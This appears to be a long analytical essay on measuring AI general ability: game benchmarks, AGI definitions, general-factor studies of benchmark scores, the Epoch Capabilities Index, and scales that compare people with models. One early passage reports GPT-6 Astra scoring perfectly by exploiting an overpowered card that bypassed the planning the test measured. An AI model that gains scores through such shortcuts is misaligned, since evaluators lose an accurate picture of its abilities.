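That result is now out of date. As of early December, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person, who achieved all 21 objectives. The human group was small, with 15 people recruited through the creators' own contacts, of whom 13 finished.

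A high score could come from playing well from the start, so Epoch also ran models with only two playthroughs and measured how much the full ten added. In July the gain was zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the experiment, and two or three for other leading models. These models now learn from practice, but they are still far from turning from novices into experts in ten games. According to an outside audit, the set-up held models back, which would mean the measured gains understate how much they can learn.

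Learning is hard to separate from finding a shortcut. In its *EBR-bench update* of October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned it because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. The ban makes sense if the aim is to measure a broad set of skills. By Chollet's definition, however, spotting a trick that earlier models had missed is a good example of efficient learning.

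His definition changes who counts as underestimated. A manager who judges a trainee by their first week's output may underestimate them, because output doesn't show how fast they are learning. Someone who judges a model by its first playthrough can make the same mistake. Someone who admires a skill without asking how much practice went into it is likely to overestimate the intelligence behind it.

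### Ten human abilities

Chollet's formula doesn't mention people, but ARC Prize defines its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also refers to people, because its standard for AGI is an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 10 in each of ten areas of ability, taken from the modern version of Carroll's hierarchy, and a total of 100 means AGI.

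| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used them in November. It also points out that the ten areas exclude six physical or sensory abilities in the human hierarchy, including smell and touch. A system could therefore reach 100 without any of these six abilities.

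Critics have focused on the total score. Under equal weights, a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next loses only 10 points, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the use of a simple average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a zero on any of them makes the result zero, as it would have for GPT-5.

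That seems too severe. The geometric mean would also give 0 to Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still did well on intelligence tests. The simple average has a milder form of the same problem. Madeleine, the well-read blind woman whom Collins and Dreyfus argued about, would lose points for visual processing no matter how well she reasoned. A person can lack one of the ten abilities and still have general intelligence, though the list may be a reasonable specification for a machine that has to replace a sighted office worker.

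Under this definition, underestimating a machine means giving it too few points in some area, so the rules for awarding points matter. Reynolds says models use very long inputs and outside storage to "fake persistence". If so, the notes that helped Opus 5.5 at Earthborne Rangers shouldn't count as long-term memory. But people also keep diaries and lists, and few would say that a doctor who consults a patient's file is faking.

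### General or universal?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is a mistake to treat people as the model of general intelligence. In December 2025 he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He holds that humans are highly specialised, and think they are general only because they can't conceive of the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", The Decoder reported. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but argued that the brain is still general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

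A counting argument supports LeCun. Suppose a task is to give the correct yes-or-no answer for every combination of *n* yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^*n* combinations, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible tasks. Two inputs allow 16 tasks, but 50 allow more than 2^(10^15). If a brain stores 10^15 bits, or ten for each of a hundred trillion connections, it can be in at most 2^(10^15) states. That is too few to learn every task with 50 inputs, and with 60 inputs the brain could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

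But nearly all of those tasks lack a pattern, so the only way to learn them is to memorise their answers. Being unable to do that is a poor reason to call someone specialised. Legg and Hutter's weights have faults, but they at least make tasks with short descriptions count for more.

Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. With unlimited paper and time, the man in Searle's Chinese room could carry out any program, and so could a cheap laptop with unlimited memory. People differ from the laptop in how much they learn from limited experience in an ordinary lifetime, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure.

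LeCun has since moved towards a similar view. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes him paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". LeCun thinks language models fail this standard because real intelligence solves new problems without prior training. The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to the models that solved them, though he could object that the models had trained on similar ones. The same objection would apply to people, since few adults try a new game without having played others.

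If LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, people overestimate it whenever they call it general, and a machine that only matched it would be specialised too. Hassabis would say that LeCun underestimates the brain. Despite this disagreement, Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both men doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results came out eight months later.

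## Do AI systems share a single general ability?

LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about how wide a range of problems a general intelligence must be able to solve. Spearman's general factor reflects only the tendency of test-takers who do well on one test to do well on others, whatever their overall level. Researchers can therefore test whether language models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, without deciding how close any model comes to human ability.

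Whether AI systems share a single general ability affects how much we can infer from a test score. If one ability underlies most of what a model can do, a high score in chemistry is a good reason to expect the model to be competent with spreadsheets. If the two skills only happen to go together, an employer who makes that inference may overestimate the model.

### Twelve tests and 591 models

Ilić and Gignac started with the 3,862 models that, in March 2024, had test results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, which could have inflated the correlations, so the researchers removed 85 per cent of the models. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in the human hierarchy: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

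All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Beyond that factor, reading and knowledge formed one cluster together, while the other two of the four broad abilities did not form clusters. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, although most of the benefit of size came below about ten billion parameters.

The average correlation between tests was 0.73 for models, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that is usual among people, but the two look fairly similar once we allow for the length and content of the tests. Models don't get tired, so a test for them can have thousands of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63. The tests also consisted entirely of text, and the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence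 test correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, because they expected a true general intelligence to show up on spatial tests as well as verbal ones, and they had no spatial tests. Their reasoning tests were also weak, because two of the three consisted of mathematical problems and none resembled the shape puzzles that psychologists use to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They were also concerned that the questions may not have been new to a language model, since it may have trained on similar text. They suggested that the scores may be better evidence of achievement, which is what a student shows in an exam after studying the textbook, but left the question open.

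Correlations alone can't show whether AI systems share a single general ability. Spearman's table consisted largely of class rankings in school subjects, which also measure achievement, and it too had a strong general factor.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran one of the tests that had been missing. They confirmed that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models a test based on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a three-by-three grid. Scores on the picture version of this test correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

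Ten models are too few for a precise figure. The models also did better when the puzzles came as text, so they may have had more trouble seeing the shapes than reasoning about them. The combined score on the matrices and two other psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the standard average. Still, the result for pictures suggests that the general factor's strength depends partly on the choice of benchmarks, because models will look more uniform on written questions alone than on a set that includes pictures.

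### Newer models are better at almost everything

Shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. The correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds alone. Spearman adjusted the boys' class rankings for age to avoid correlations that only reflect age differences.

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between language model rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the benchmarks are in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Age can have the same effect when children of different ages take the same tests.

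Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main result uses five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all five. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each of these benchmarks. Suppose that the figure was 60 per cent for all five and that they had nothing else in common. Each pair would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component's share would be

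(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68 per cent.

Dates alone could therefore produce a general factor stronger than the usual human one, even if AI systems shared no general ability, but not one as strong as Krakauer's.

To see what else the benchmarks share, researchers adjust for date. They fit a line to each benchmark's scores over time, keep only how far each model lies above or below the line, and repeat the analysis on those differences. If two benchmarks correlate with each other at *r*₁₂ and with release date at *r*₁ and *r*₂, the adjusted correlation is

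(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

For example, if two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with date, their adjusted correlation is (0.8 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.61. If they correlated with each other at 0.49, the adjusted correlation would be zero.

In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent after accounting for the models' age. So even among models of the same age, some are better than others at most things.

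However, adjusting for release date also removes some real progress, because later models have better training data and methods. If developers had found a way to raise a single general ability a little every month, the adjustment would remove much of that ability's variation along with any coincidental correlation. The adjusted figure shows how much the benchmarks have in common beyond what release dates predict, but it can't show why the scores rose together.

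### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component's share in each, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Krakauer, developers had all been making their models larger and training them on more data, so the models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, and some models became much better at hard mathematics and science than at simpler tasks.

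The 64 per cent figure is very weak evidence for this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain a little over 60 per cent of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

Krakauer has better evidence from the two middle periods. With a fifth benchmark added, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between them, and each period was too short for release dates to matter much. But each period had only seven models. The models in the later period may also have been closer together in ability, which weakens correlations, just as it does when a study includes only employees a firm has already selected. He checked for further factors with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same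 size. It kept one factor in every group of models large enough to test.

### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something different?

Some newer benchmarks imitate jobs instead of exams. If they measure a separate ability, a company choosing a model for office work should pay more attention to them than to a general score. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they do, using the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, as of 6 July 2026.

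Zhu's data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results are based on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In one of these, GDPval, judges compare different models' attempts at professional tasks, and in another, agents carry out banking procedures.

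Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance. This isn't comparable with Krakauer's 90 per cent, because common variance excludes whatever is specific to one benchmark. On Krakauer's measure, Zhu's figure was 79 per cent. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in configurations' scores on the factor (*R*² = 0.505).

Adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6 per cent. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of 15 points would confirm a large effect of date, and so reported that the test had failed. The 0.1-point shortfall hardly matters, because the margin of error ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When the analysis included only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points.

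The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept a single factor before and after the adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended most on the same one. But a test of factual knowledge depended on that factor more strongly than two of the four economic benchmarks did, so the factor is hard to interpret as an ability to do paid work.

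Zhu then hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the differences in economic scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but too consistent to be likely due to chance. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

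The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which add up a fixed contribution from each factor, but reversed with tree-based methods, which sort the configurations into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The linear results deserve more weight because the tree-based methods were less accurate even with a single average, and 96 configurations is little data for them.

Finding one factor is compatible with predicting better with three, because a second factor can be too small to distinguish from random noise in a sample of 96 and still carry some useful information. For a company choosing a model, the average score provides most of the useful information, and the separate scores add a little. Zhu's test does not show whether exam-style benchmarks alone would be enough to predict the economic ones, because whenever one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three helped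 to predict it.

### One ability or many investments?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance, and the second was of borderline significance by parallel analysis. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents.

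Epoch describes two possible explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises this ability improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The contingent explanation repeats Thomson's objection to Spearman, except that developers' budgets, not overlapping mental abilities, produce the correlations.

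The author takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if progress in one field carried over to all the others. But this spending isn't decisive evidence, because specialised training may also improve performance elsewhere.

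In a contingent world, a high general score is a good guide only to tasks that developers have worked on or similar ones. Someone who relies on it for an unusual task will probably overestimate the model. To find out which world we live in, researchers could test models on tasks unlike anything in their training and see whether the results follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the training included. A developer could run a more direct experiment, impossible with schoolchildren, by training copies of one model on different skills and checking what else improved in each copy.

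### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Combining benchmarks also has a practical purpose. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. The benchmark then no longer separates good models from better ones, and its replacement is usually too hard for older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

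Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent.

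A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model needs to be only 1 unit above the difficulty to score 88 per cent.

The formula lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose both benchmarks in this table have a slope of 1.

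| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | not tested | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | not tested |
| Model C | 88% | 27% |

Model C is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one. Model A is level with the hard benchmark and model B is level with the easy one, so A is 3 units more capable than B.

Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

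The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch's public index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 gets 150.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption for simplicity, then checked how well it worked. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern much like Epoch's second component, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

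### Order without distances

Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. We could conclude that AI is now improving more than twice as fast only if the index were an interval scale, on which a one-point difference means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius.

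Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has such a scale. The distances between models on the ECI depend partly on the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, raising a benchmark score from 27 to 50 per cent counts about as much as raising it from 88 to 95 per cent. With a straight line, the first improvement would count more than three times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted the data about equally well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve would move individual models a little without altering the broad trend.

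Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. People design new benchmarks to separate the best current models, and since 2024 many of these have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By his calculation, scores on benchmarks released since the start of 2024 rise about 1.5 times as steeply with model ability as scores on earlier ones. The index may therefore be rising faster partly because the questions have changed. Its formula is meant to distinguish steeper benchmarks from better models, but this works only if every benchmark's curve is assumed to have the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores show which models are better but not by how much.

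Progress also sped up in 2024 on another measure, the time horizons estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Lewis suggests that the way the measure was built may explain the speed-up, because it joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the pace changes at about the join. He calls this explanation "far from conclusive", because a real acceleration would fit the same data.

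Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The ECI shows much steadier progress over the same period. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures agree closely if each unit on their scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year, their estimate of the trend, therefore looks explosive when plotted as time horizons, which become more than seven times as long every year.

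Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions would not measure how much more intelligent one system is than another. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, we can't conclude that the first is 50 per cent better at maths. Chess ratings avoid this problem because being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning games, but there is no equivalent contest for intelligence.

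A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that engineers manage without a perfect scale by choosing an outcome they care about and finding measurements that predict it. This is a reasonable defence of using the index to make predictions, but it doesn't justify general statements about how fast AI is improving, because different outcomes may improve at very different rates.

The order of the models still holds if Lewis's argument is right. When he replaced the ECI scores with ranks, the ranks correlated with the original scores at about 0.97, so the overall picture depends very little on the exact distances between models. We can also still compare distances that differ greatly. Hardly anyone doubts that the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is wider than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Similarly, we can say that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is,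 without having a unit of democracy.

Someone can therefore be wrong about which of two models is more capable, or about how a model will score on a particular test, but there is no fixed amount by which they overestimate its general capability. Lewis recommends asking narrower questions whose answers have their own units, such as how many security incidents AI causes or what customers will pay for an upgrade. The price of an upgrade measures what the difference between the models is worth to buyers, not how much more capable the new one is.

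## What happens when people and AI systems are placed on the same scale?

Ranking models against one another does not show where people would rank. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged that Epoch AI's index had no figure for people at launch. Most of the benchmarks behind it were not designed with people in mind either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of human performance.

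The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes a first attempt to add people to the scale. The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group in the formula as if it were another model. When the lab included every benchmark, the formula gave average people a higher capability score than PhD-level experts.

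This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, several of which were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The formula estimates a test's difficulty largely from how models do on it, so average people got a lot of credit for answering questions they found easy. The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones, and the order of the groups became more plausible.

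| Group | Who is in it | Estimated capability | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | Specialists, mostly with PhDs | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top Performer | The best individuals on record | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

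A reader objected that the claims couldn't be true as worded, because average people, generalists and experts were all still employable. The lab had limited its claims to the tests, but the choice of tests also determined the result.

### Why one axis fails

The human groups were ranked in the wrong order partly because of missing data. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100 per cent on tests that average people nearly always pass, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. More testing might therefore correct the order.

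A single capability scale can't match the order of people and models on every test if each does better on a different one. In Epoch's formula, a score depends on capability minus the test's difficulty, multiplied by a positive slope and passed through a curve that always rises. Whichever has the higher capability, a group of people or a model, therefore gets the higher predicted score on every test.

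- The people do better on test 1: σ(*α*₁(*P* − *D*₁)) > σ(*α*₁(*M* − *D*₁)), so *P* > *M*.
- The model does better on test 2: σ(*α*₂(*M* − *D*₂)) > σ(*α*₂(*P* − *D*₂)), so *M* > *P*.

The two inequalities can't both be true. Making either test harder or easier doesn't help, because each test's difficulty appears on both sides of its inequality. Replacing the curve with any other that always rises doesn't help either. Chance could explain a small reversal, but many people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles and do no better than guessing on graduate-level science, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Fitting the formula to such scores can only produce a compromise that depends on how many tests of each kind are in the data.

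### Four abilities instead of one

In late August 2026 the lab finished a second version, which gives every test-taker four abilities. In outline, the predicted score is

score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*).

- *θ*₁ to *θ*₄ are the test-taker's abilities.
- *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the benchmark's loadings, which are positive and set how much each ability counts.
- *d* is the benchmark's difficulty.
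- *g* is the score from pure guessing, such as 25 per cent on questions with four options.

Measuring two abilities separately is enough to remove the contradiction. Suppose people have an ability of 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and an AI model has 0 and 3. Suppose also that each test draws on only one ability, has a loading of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and can't be answered correctly by guessing. People would then score 88 per cent on puzzles and 27 per cent on science, and the model would score 50 and 95 per cent.

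The lab entered nine human groups: the four in the table, committees of the first three, and two groups of high-school students. It also entered each model at each level of reasoning effort. The average test-taker had about six scores, and the grid of test-takers and benchmarks was 94 per cent empty. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation converged on two different sets of axes.

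To narrow this down, the lab added two assumptions. The first fixed the order of some human groups. For instance, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. Other groups, such as top performers and committees of experts, were not ranked against each other. The second, looser assumption was that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the one before, though the scores could override this. With these assumptions, every run produced the same four axes. To name each axis, the lab looked at which benchmarks depended almost entirely on it.

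The extra axes clearly improve prediction. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts scores left out of the fit, four axes beat one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, and beat three by 191. But people supplied only 52 of the scores, so most of the improvement probably comes from describing differences between AI models. This is compatible with Zhu's finding that one factor accounts for most of the differences in AI models' scores and a few more add useful detail.

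### Where the models came out

Six of the ten runs placed the human groups in one way and four in another. Both placements described the scores equally well.

| Axis | Benchmarks that best define it | Leading models in six runs | Leading models in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which asks where a ball will land | Above average people, around or just below skilled generalists, below experts | Below average people |
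| Science | WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons), GPQA and FrontierMath | Above every human group | Above every human group |
| Agentic work | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every human group |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the main tests | The same, by a wider margin |

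The science result is the firmest. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put the probability that models had passed every human group at 85 to 95 per cent, and the groups' positions on the scale hardly changed between the two sets of runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 0.946, experts in the relevant subject 0.812 and PhD-level people from other subjects 0.219. The lab reports that a separate group of experts recruited by OpenAI scored 0.697, so the best model leads whichever expert group is used.

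On agentic work, the four minority runs placed the human groups an average of 2.71 units lower than the six majority runs did. The unit is arbitrary, but the lab mostly based its forecasts on models whose ability it knew to within a standard deviation of 0.33, and this gap is about eight times as large. Six of the ten runs produced the majority version, but that doesn't make it 60 per cent likely, because the number of runs that end up in each version depends partly on where they start. We can't yet tell from the data whether the best models had only just caught up with skilled generalists or were about to overtake committees of experts.

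### How much comes from the assumptions

There is little direct evidence that experts are ahead on puzzles. Domain experts contributed 13 scores, all in science or mathematics, and none on the three benchmarks that best define the puzzle axis. Top performers contributed only two scores, from a general reasoning test and a geography benchmark. Both groups' position on puzzles therefore comes largely from the assumed ordering and the scores of the groups below them. One important score from those lower groups is the 98 per cent that STEM graduates achieved on ARC-AGI-1, which the lab classed as a committee's score in its first version and as the score of individual generalists in its second.

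The ordering is reasonable for group averages, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But it doesn't show how large the gaps between groups are. When the lab forecast that models would match experts on puzzles by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028, it was estimating how far models were from groups that hadn't taken the main puzzle tests.

The agentic axis has a similar gap, because none of the three benchmarks that best define it has a human score. The most relevant human result is 72 per cent on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. It comes from computer science students who didn't know the software, so "level with skilled generalists" means little more here than level with those students. Two more figures, for finance and law, measure how often human experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the work.

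All these comparisons also assume that a given benchmark is equally difficult for people and models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, call this measurement invariance and warn that putting more kinds of test-taker on a common scale doesn't make their scores equivalent. Without this assumption, the scale couldn't compare people with machines. If every test had one difficulty for people and another for models, we could add 5 to the ability of every human group and 5 to every test's difficulty for people without changing any predicted scores, so people could be placed anywhere relative to the models. Using four axes relaxes the assumption, because a test can be hard in one way and easy in another, but the loadings and difficulties must still be the same for people and models.

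### The models of autumn 2026

The lab's fit predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, the best AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were both above 95 per cent, while the lab puts the average person at 77 and 60 per cent respectively. The four runs that put leading models below the average person are now hard to believe, at least on puzzles of this type.

It is harder to say whether experts are still ahead. As Epoch AI explains, a benchmark is poor at separating test-takers who score close to 100 per cent, and an expert has almost no room to beat the best models. The near-perfect human score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't help, because it is the score of a panel, not of individuals.

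ARC-AGI-3 would be a better source of evidence, but Astra outperformed members of the public there, and ARC Prize hadn't selected them for skill at puzzles. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the finer details should be read with some caution. Astra's result is good evidence that a model can beat ordinary people at unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show how models compare with experts.

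Newer evidence on agentic work suggests that the minority runs overestimate the models' abilities. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. If the models were about to overtake committees of experts at long tasks, they should have done better, unless Epoch's tasks need abilities that the agentic benchmarks don't test.

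### Is the science lead only recall?

According to the lab, every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on its science axis, though few people would say the 2023 models were better at science than human scientists. The lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which reward recall across a whole field, whereas a researcher knows a small part of a field very well.

The weapons-related chemistry questions fit this explanation. People with PhDs in the field scored 0.433 on them and the best model scored 0.809. Each question has four options, so someone who knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest should score

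*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

By this formula, the experts knew about 24 per cent of the answers and the model about 75 per cent. A chemist who spends a career on catalysts has no reason to remember most answers outside that field. The experts' low score reflects their specialisation and is very weak evidence of how well they do chemistry.

Recall is a less convincing explanation for the other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, teams of strong undergraduates and specialists together solved 35 per cent in four and a half hours, with internet access. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Finding the fault in an experiment takes some reasoning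 about that experiment, however many facts one remembers. Recall probably explains why models passed experts so early on this axis, but not all of their current lead.

GPQA Diamond can't add much more evidence. A model that scores 94.6 per cent has little left to gain on it, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation.

### What "above human level" can mean

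In the strictest sense, a model is above a group of people if it is at least as good as they are on every ability and better on at least one. In the majority runs, no model was above skilled generalists or experts in this sense, and neither group was above the models, because the people did better on the puzzles and the models did better on the science. The comparison with average people can't be settled this way until someone runs the older question-answering tests on a leading model.

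A looser comparison uses a weighted total, so the answer depends on the weights. If people score 2 on puzzles and −1 on science, and a model scores 0 and 3, the model leads by 1.5 to 0.5 with equal weights. If puzzles get three-quarters of the weight, people lead by 1.25 to 0.75. *A Definition of AGI* uses equal weights, which are simple, but test scores can't show that they are correct.

The term "human level" is also less definite than it sounds. The lab's Domain Expert is a biologist on the biology tests, a chemist on the chemistry tests and, on one mathematics test, a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. No one person has all this expertise, so a model could fall slightly short of this composite in every subject and still know far more than any single scientist.

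The weights for a particular job depend on the work, but a weighted total can still mislead. The lab's formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, as an encyclopaedic memory may do in an exam. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities together, but the calculation didn't converge on an answer. Some jobs need several abilities at once. An employer filling one has to find out how the model performs on the weakest of those abilities, and compare that with how the people who would otherwise do the work perform on it.

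## What makes a test of a person against a machine fair?

A model can score lower than a group of people because it lacks an ability they have, or because it took the test under worse conditions. It can score higher because it has more of the ability, or because it found the answers in a way the designers didn't foresee. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, so we also have to look at how the researchers ran the test.

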